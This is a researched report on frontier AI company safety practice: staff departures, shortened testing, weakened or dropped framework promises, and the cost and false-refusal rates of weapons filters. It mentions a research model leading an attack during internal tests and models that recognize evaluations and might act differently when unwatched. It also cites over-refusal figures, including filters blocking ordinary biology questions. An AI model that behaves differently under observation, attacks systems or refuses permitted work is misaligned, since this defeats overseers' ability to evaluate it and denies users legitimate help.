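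A research model led the Hugging Face attack during internal tests, where the benefits of learning from customers can't justify weak containment. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after nearly nine years, agreed with Robinson's central criticism that safety practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. He also said that Robinson had not arrived believing in AI doom.

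Others questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes commenters who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. That would be useful to know but hard to interpret, because a person who still holds shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company, while a person who has sold them all does not. Robinson disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm after resigning. OpenAI itself reported that the shutdown system failed, so that claim does not depend on his motives.

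### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and were main authors on a paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought. In August, OpenAI had made this kind of safeguard compulsory for many of its tests.

Safety researchers fired by OpenAI say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. On October 8 they published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leaders, warning that the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

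The researchers know what they did and what they had said about safety, but they inferred the company's motive. OpenAI knows what its investigation found, but outsiders can't check how serious the violation was. Both sides could be right, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Achiam didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he said the kind of information the dismissed researchers had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. It would also help to know who received the information and whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for doing the same thing.

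OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company was also unhappy about a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

We can't tell from these cases whether OpenAI rejected any particular safeguard. But the dismissals may still affect later recommendations, whatever the true reason for them. Safety staff who can only advise have to gather evidence and share it with colleagues who might support them. If they are unsure which kinds of sharing could get them dismissed, they will probably share less. A clear written rule with examples would make them less hesitant without letting them publish trade secrets.

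### Warnings from Anthropic and about unreleased models

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). He wrote that he had seen pressure within the organization to set aside what mattered most, but named no specific incident. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Coxon made a prediction similar to that of Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%.

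CBS News reported in a video that an Anthropic whistleblower also stood by a warning about AI made in testimony that autumn. Testimony is most useful here when the witness identifies a decision. Rosie Campbell's evidence about the GPT-4 trial in India, for example, concerned a review that Microsoft had skipped. Even a correct warning about the future of AI may not show which safeguards a company has refused.

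Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, published on November 24, 2026, drew on more than 20 interviews with people who knew of discussions inside the companies, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Those people described a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether humans could keep control of it. Some experts thought humans could, while others wanted to pause the training of new models.

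Researchers at both companies had observed that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had said so publicly in September. Some staff inferred from this that a model could look safe in tests and act quite differently elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it is a better reason to be uncertain about a model than to conclude that the model is dangerous. The interviews were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of the interviewees had tested the models themselves.

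Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down. After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said that rapid development and safety did not necessarily conflict, and that the company would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe. Both companies also restricted customers' access to some models because of the models' cyberattack capabilities. But neither these restrictions nor a veto over releases would address the researchers' worry about models that staff are already using internally.

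### How long OpenAI tests its models

Complaints about hurried launches became prominent in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike had seen part of this first-hand, because his team had struggled to get enough computing power. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, although the company had pledged a fifth. Leike also said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

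OpenAI had announced GPT-4o four days before Leike published his criticism. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the team testing the model for catastrophic risks had about a week to do so. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners.

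In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days for evaluations that had once taken months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason through problems, before its release. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

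The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the six months covered the whole period between training GPT-4 and releasing it, while the week for GPT-4o was one team's schedule. Automation may also explain some of the difference, since software can work through questions overnight that people once did by hand. But it helps least with dangers nobody has thought of yet. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the tests, much longer than the week the GPT-4o team had.

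Some evidence suggests that time for testing remained short in 2026. In July, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly", in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The outside evaluator Apollo Research then had only a short period with GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元. Apollo concluded that the model's good behavior didn't prove whether it was aligned, because the model so often recognized tests and Apollo had so little time.

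OpenAI has since delayed parts of Astra's release by weeks and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so a launch date can now move when tests go badly. This doesn't show that testers routinely get more time. A system card could show whether they do by stating how many days each group had with the final version of the model.

### Safety teams under research leaders

OpenAI has repeatedly changed where its safety staff work. The table combines Gizmodo's timeline of departures with other reports of the changes.

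| Date | Team | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved after its leaders left | Spreading the work across research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for highly capable AI | Dissolved as its leader, Miles Brundage, left | Staff moved to other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Disbanded; its leader, Achiam, became chief futurist | Routine reorganization |
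| July 2026 | Safety teams | Moved under Mia Glaese, head of research and safety | Involving safety staff earlier |
| August 2026 | Preparedness | Specialists now work within existing teams | Denied having disbanded the team |

The leadership of OpenAI's safety and ethics work also changed. Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in November 2024, and her successor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported another official stepping down on the day OpenAI published its new *Preparedness Framework*. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

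Mark Chen defended the July merger by saying safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The interview studies support his view that joining a project early is valuable. But the same executive is now responsible for both research progress and the people who may need to delay it. A safety lead who reports to a different executive can at least take a disagreement higher without going around her own boss.

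In September, after the merger, Saachi Jain, who had taken over from Heidecke and reported to Glaese, publicly explained why OpenAI was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety team under research leaders can still be part of a decision to stop a launch, at least when the model does badly on tests. Frequent reorganization may do more damage than any particular reporting line, because safety staff lose their allies, as Ali's interviewees did, and a written safety process is harder to follow when the people it names keep changing jobs.

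### What a departure proves

Lawfare published a strong argument for taking resignations seriously. People such as Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, believed that AI could be catastrophic, and by leaving they gave up perhaps their best chance to reduce the risk. If they were sincere, they would have left only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

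Resigning does not always mean giving up the chance to help. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued the same kind of research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, also moved to Anthropic in 2024, and said he was not leaving for lack of support. Someone may also quit because of exhaustion, a better offer or a quarrel with a manager, and several of these reasons can apply at once.

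Many departures are better evidence than one if there is a baseline to compare them with. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left, or around 14 of about 30 people, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). That loss would be much more alarming if product teams had lost a tenth of their staff over the same months than if they had lost a third.

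Departures are more informative when the person objects to a particular decision. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, opposed its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. According to Intelligibberish, she wrote that it created a "potential for manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand". OpenAI had said that ads would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig described a possible harm, but outsiders can study the ads and check the company's promise, which they can't do with a general complaint about culture.

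The number of public critics can misrepresent how common a complaint is, because satisfied employees rarely publish essays and dissatisfied ones may not be free to. For example, two companies might each have 200 safety staff. At the first, 20 think managers ignore their advice, and 40% of them say so publicly. At the second, 80 think so, but only 10% of them say so publicly. Each company would have eight public critics, although the complaint is four times as common at the second.

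Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Some of the public criticism since then may come from people who would previously have stayed silent, so it is hard to tell from the number of critics whether OpenAI now treats safety staff better or worse.

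## Written safety promises and what became of them

Public criticism reveals little about how often a company follows safety advice. Written promises are easier to check, and Anthropic has the fullest record of them. It published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026, and still listed the last one as current in early December.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

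Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter level of safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't do so, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". PC Gamer quoted this passage after Anthropic dropped the promise.

According to GovAI, the 2023 version of the promise already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

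Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and changed the main clauses as follows.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower and makes an effort to match better safeguards if the cost is similar |
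| Protecting models from theft by hostile states | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Public goals, and a report on the remaining risk |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals |

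Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped while the others carried on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

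Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time laboratory trials ended, stronger models were available. Some of the highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. GovAI adds that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

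The argument about rivals depends on how they would react. A pause would mostly send Anthropic's customers elsewhere if nobody followed its example, but it could greatly reduce the total risk if it persuaded governments or other developers that the danger was real. GovAI thought a pause would have been a credible signal, and that a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention if the company released the model anyway. No leading developer had tried a long pause by then, so neither side had much evidence. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

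Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) criticized the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked the company for admitting that it wouldn't keep its promises, but said it had still broken them. The old exception covered cases where a rival had gone first and Anthropic would add little risk, but the new policy lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, another longtime critic, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

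Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new commitments let outsiders verify more. GovAI's researchers were negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. That is a fair defense of the 2026 decision, but it doesn't excuse the years in which employees and outsiders believed the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accusing the critic of not having read the policy.

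### Changes shortly before a threshold

Two smaller promises changed in 2025, just before Anthropic first had to apply its third safety level, ASL-3.

On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

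Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen if somebody found a general way around its filters than if an employee stole the weights, which few employees would be capable of doing. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rest on any new discovery, and Anthropic could have made it when it rewrote the standard in October 2024. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it could have met the older standard by May 22. If it couldn't, the footnote edit meant it didn't have to either delay the launch or break the policy.

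Anthropic's second promise was to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. In March 2025, it dropped part of that promise, a commitment to prepare the next level's tests in advance. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reported that the May policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had also promised were missing.

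The timing was even closer in 2026. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and a model that crossed it would have required the written case in the table above. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, so it continued part of the work the rule would have required.

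The new threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic has revised it twice. In April, it clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI speeds up research a great deal but overall progress isn't getting faster. For example, if progress would otherwise have fallen to half its earlier pace and AI tools double it, the tools are responsible for half of all progress, but the pace is unchanged, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably stay steady. That may be right, but applying the rule requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving overall, and Anthropic makes that estimate itself.

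### A pause without a promise

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on two other delays: the company had held back the general release of new models because its software for detecting misuse wasn't good enough, and it had limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

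Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The six-week delay probably falls short of that. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests investors weren't worried about the cost. Still, the company delayed valuable models when no known rule required it, which counts against the idea that it would never slow down without a binding promise.

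But a voluntary pause is easier to end. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but reports of the announcement mention no test the company has to pass. He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait.

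Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Nobody outside the company can show that Anthropic has broken this promise, because the promise depends on what its leaders believe. His promise to let in outside evaluators with access like an employee's was much more specific. Anthropic made that promise in the autumn, and by the end of November groups such as METR and SecureBio were working inside the company.

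### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI adopted its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) compared this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This comparison slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new framework also requires safeguards for dangerous models. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI insisted that it would be cautious about relaxing its requirements.

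OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of the clause and has not announced one. But the clause may influence decisions even if OpenAI never uses it. A safety lead who asks for a month's delay has a weaker case if everyone knows that OpenAI could relax the rules after a rival's launch.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tests for under the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had reached "medium" on this measure. That was the highest rating at which the old framework allowed release. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, and added categories for models that copy themselves or hide their abilities. Some safety experts publicly praised the company for releasing the new framework voluntarily.

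In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, as the existing rule for its framework's highest threshold required. It then announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to eWeek. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its threshold for automated research while still arguing that no model had crossed it.

### Google DeepMind's stricter revisions

The written rules in Google DeepMind's framework have mostly become stricter. The first version, in May 2024, listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but did not specify much of the procedure. In February 2025, the company added a process for approving the release of dangerous models and a section on AI that deliberately deceives the people in charge of it. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion under its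 own framework. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

These additions require little of Google until a model reaches one of the thresholds, so they don't yet show that Google will accept a delay. By early 2025, Google had also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

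In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. The figure sounds precise, but it isn't. Suppose OpenAI could do 100 units of computing in the first year and this doubled annually, giving 1,500 units over four years. The promise could mean:

- 20% of all computing over the four years: 0.2 × 1,500 = 300 units
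- 20% of the first year's capacity, every year: 0.2 × 100 × 4 = 80 units
- 20% of the first year's capacity, spread over four years: 0.2 × 100 = 20 units

The largest of these is 15 times the smallest.

The team apparently didn't get even the smallest amount of computing the promise could have meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised resources, according to people familiar with the team's work. Quartz, which received no immediate reply from OpenAI, reported that company leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, on what Tech Brew describes as the oldest hardware. That is well below the 5% the team would have received in the first year under the smallest reading of the promise, if OpenAI had spread the computing evenly.

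We know about the shortfall only because people who had worked with the team talked to journalists. OpenAI has never published figures that would let outsiders check. It could argue that it still had three years to catch up when it dissolved the team in May 2024, or that safety work elsewhere in the company should count.

### Late safety reports and a scorecard

Companies have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and took weeks to publish a safety report. The first version, published in April, was "light on details", according to Lovely. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report about six weeks later.

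A report that arrives after six weeks still has some value, but by then millions of people may have used the model, and outsiders have lost the chance to object beforehand. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also point to a weakness in the promise. A company that owes a report only for "frontier" or finished models can avoid publishing one by labeling the model differently.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, which most of the companies had made in 2023. It used a detailed rubric based on the commitments and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first companies and so had less time to comply. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with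 at least 60%.

The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company that protects its weights well without disclosing it would score the same as one that leaves them unprotected. The researchers found that the commitments were often vaguely worded, and blamed the White House for creating no way to monitor them. The rubric also omits promises that companies made elsewhere. OpenAI came first even though it had reportedly failed to keep its 20% pledge, which it made in the same month as its White House commitments.

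### Which kinds of promise last

The table sorts these promises by form. It covers the most prominent cases and isn't a random sample.

| Form | Promise | What happened | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated public deliverable | Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months | Published reports in February and August 2026 | Yes |
| Dated public deliverable | Several companies: a safety report with each major model | Usually kept, sometimes late or missing | Yes, unless the company disputes that the model counts |
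| Numerical threshold | Anthropic: test models every three months | Three days late once, then changed to six months | Only if the company reports its dates |
| Numerical threshold | Anthropic: extra measures once AI doubles the pace of progress | Revised twice in five months | Hardly |
| Conditional pause | Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Dropped in February 2026 | Partly, because the company judges the condition |
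| Conditional pause | OpenAI: slow down a model at the Critical level | Kept in August 2026 | Partly, for the same reason |
| Share of resources | OpenAI: 20% of computing for alignment | Not delivered, according to people familiar with the team | No |
| General intention | Anthropic: "strongly consider" pausing to make models safer | A delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 | No, because considering a pause is enough to keep it |

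Promises to deliver something by a set date have the best record. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and has met several goals from its roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method for getting around its own filters that worked at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of January 1, 2027, and reports that the company finished on October 6, 2026. This was a research problem that Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in solving, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

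These deliverables are probably easier to keep because they seldom delay a launch. A company can conclude in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and still release the model. The promises that companies dropped or failed to keep would have required them to delay a release or give up a large share of their chips.

The ASL-3 safeguards are an important exception. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, even though it wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold. They included filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build them and describes the cost as reasonable. A conditional promise can therefore work when the company knows exactly what it has to build and can afford it. Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, and before reaching them, it gave up its promise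 to pause.

### Learning or retreat

Companies defend these revisions as learning. Anthropic has called its policy a "living document" from the start, and nobody in 2023 knew which tests would work. Some changes fit this defense well. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for finding out what a model could do. It concluded that testing every three months led to rushed work, and switched to every six months.

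The removal of protection against insiders in May 2025 is less convincing as learning, because Anthropic hadn't yet applied ASL-3 to a model and so had no experience of running one under it. The February 2026 rewrite falls in between. Anthropic had discovered that biological risk is hard to measure, and other researchers could check this. But uncertainty about a threshold can also be a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had treated it that way in May 2025.

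If a company changes its safety rules only because it is learning, it should sometimes find that a rule was too weak and tighten it, even if the rule can delay a launch. In 2026, Anthropic gave its outside trustees more power over reviews and published more about its risks, but it loosened the rules that could have forced it to stop. OpenAI's new requirement to monitor models during tests is a better example of learning that led to a stricter rule, though it came only after the Hugging Face attack.

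A company that finds a promise unworkable can also replace it with one that would hurt the company if broken. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval for models above a certain capability level.

Companies could make the two easier to tell apart by delaying any change that weakens a rule. Under its current policy, Anthropic may publish a revision on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had been required to wait 90 days and keep applying the old rule to models already in training, the May 14, 2025 change would not have covered Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the older security standard, postpone the launch or admit it was breaking its own policy.

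## What safeguards cost in computing, refusals and use

Anthropic has described the cost of its ASL-3 filters as reasonable, and its published research on such filters includes cost figures. Measuring a safeguard's cost can help it survive, because a product manager can compare the cost with her budget and engineers can try to reduce it. But a measured cost can also count against a safeguard if nobody has measured the harm it prevents. Who bears the burden also matters. The company pays for extra computing, people with harmless requests get false refusals, and the product team has to explain any fall in use.

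### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that read both the user's message and the model's answer and stop conversations that seem to help with weapons. Each filter is a language model, so it uses extra computing on every request. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would have made the product nearly unusable.

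The team then gave the filters many more examples of harmless questions and built them from a smaller model. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 refusals, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. With broader rules that included biological and nuclear weapons, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which subjects the filter covers.

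*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5% of the computing its predecessor used. A simple check screens every request by reusing internal calculations the model already makes as it writes an answer, which adds almost no computing. Only the most suspicious 5.5% or so of requests go to a larger filter. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses in the new system.

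Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. If running a model costs $100 million a year, they would add about $1 million, compared with $23.7 million for the first version. An executive looking for savings would probably ask about a $23.7 million expense every year but might never notice one of $1 million.

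| System | Subjects covered | Requests affected | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused | No figure, but it used larger filters |
| Improved version, broad rules | The same | About 1.74% refused | No separate figure |
| Improved version, narrow rules | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% |
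| 2026 successor | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% flagged | About 1% on Opus 4 |

Anthropic's announcement used flattering comparisons. It reported an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues, in their own comparison, list the previous system's refusal rate on real traffic as 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the filter scored real requests without affecting what users received. The 1% applies to Opus, Anthropic's more expensive line of models at the time, so the same filter would add a larger percentage to a cheaper model.

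The company's view of the original filters' overhead also changed. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that the filters "maintain deployment viability". A year later, when presenting a system with lower overhead, the company's researchers wrote that the original overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the first system.

Anthropic began using the filters in May 2025, when its own policy required them and the less burdensome version didn't exist, so a low burden doesn't explain why it adopted them. OpenAI also kept its monitoring of model tests after the Hugging Face attack, despite the burden. The burden probably matters more when a company decides whether to extend a safeguard. Anthropic now runs automated checks on every request to its Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the checks also scan files, search results and the model's memory, and they cover cybersecurity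 as well as biology.

A filter that takes little compute still protects only the traffic it screens. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms through outside vendors. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the system. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap, which nobody could have found from the published refusal rates.

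### Accepting false refusals to avoid a delay

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters much broader than it wanted. They blocked almost all questions about biology, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explained that building more precise filters first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The broad filters let it release the model for everything else.

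Anthropic also made each mistake less disruptive for users by sending most flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still got an answer. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and an answer from a weaker model isn't a refusal.

By August, the company had rewritten the biology rules and reduced these switches by about 85%. It said it had checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and ambiguous requests, but its announcement didn't include how many harmful requests each version missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop, if any, came from weaker protection rather than more accurate filtering. By contrast, in June Anthropic had added a cybersecurity filter that closed a reported weakness but flagged more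 harmless coding requests, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

These decisions also took staff time, which percentages of computing don't include. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

An average refusal rate can hide how often a particular group of users is refused. If 1% of requests concern biology and a filter blocks a third of them, the overall rate is only 0.33%, but biologists may stop using the product. *BioFirewall* (2026) includes an outside test of how Claude models responded to biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is far too large to be. So a company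 can sometimes remove most false refusals without losing much protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but it also refused no toxins, so a low rate of false refusals is not enough to recommend a filter.

### Safeguards that change how much people use a product

Engineers made the weapons filters use less computing power without changing their purpose. With a safeguard such as a break reminder, it is harder to avoid reducing use without changing the purpose, because the reminder works by getting people to stop.

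Less flattering replies may not reduce use, even if people like them less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an "objective" version of a chatbot below the ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Yet they exchanged about as many messages with it per discussion, an average of 3.57 against 3.38 with the ordinary version. A company would therefore see a clear loss in ratings but none in conversation length. Such short conversations can't show whether people would come back the next day.

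People seem to prefer flattering AI systems when they can compare them with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants also had more confidence in a flattering model's ability and integrity. A company that makes its chatbot more honest therefore has some reason to worry about losing users to a rival, although almost half of the 500 people chose the neutral or challenging system.

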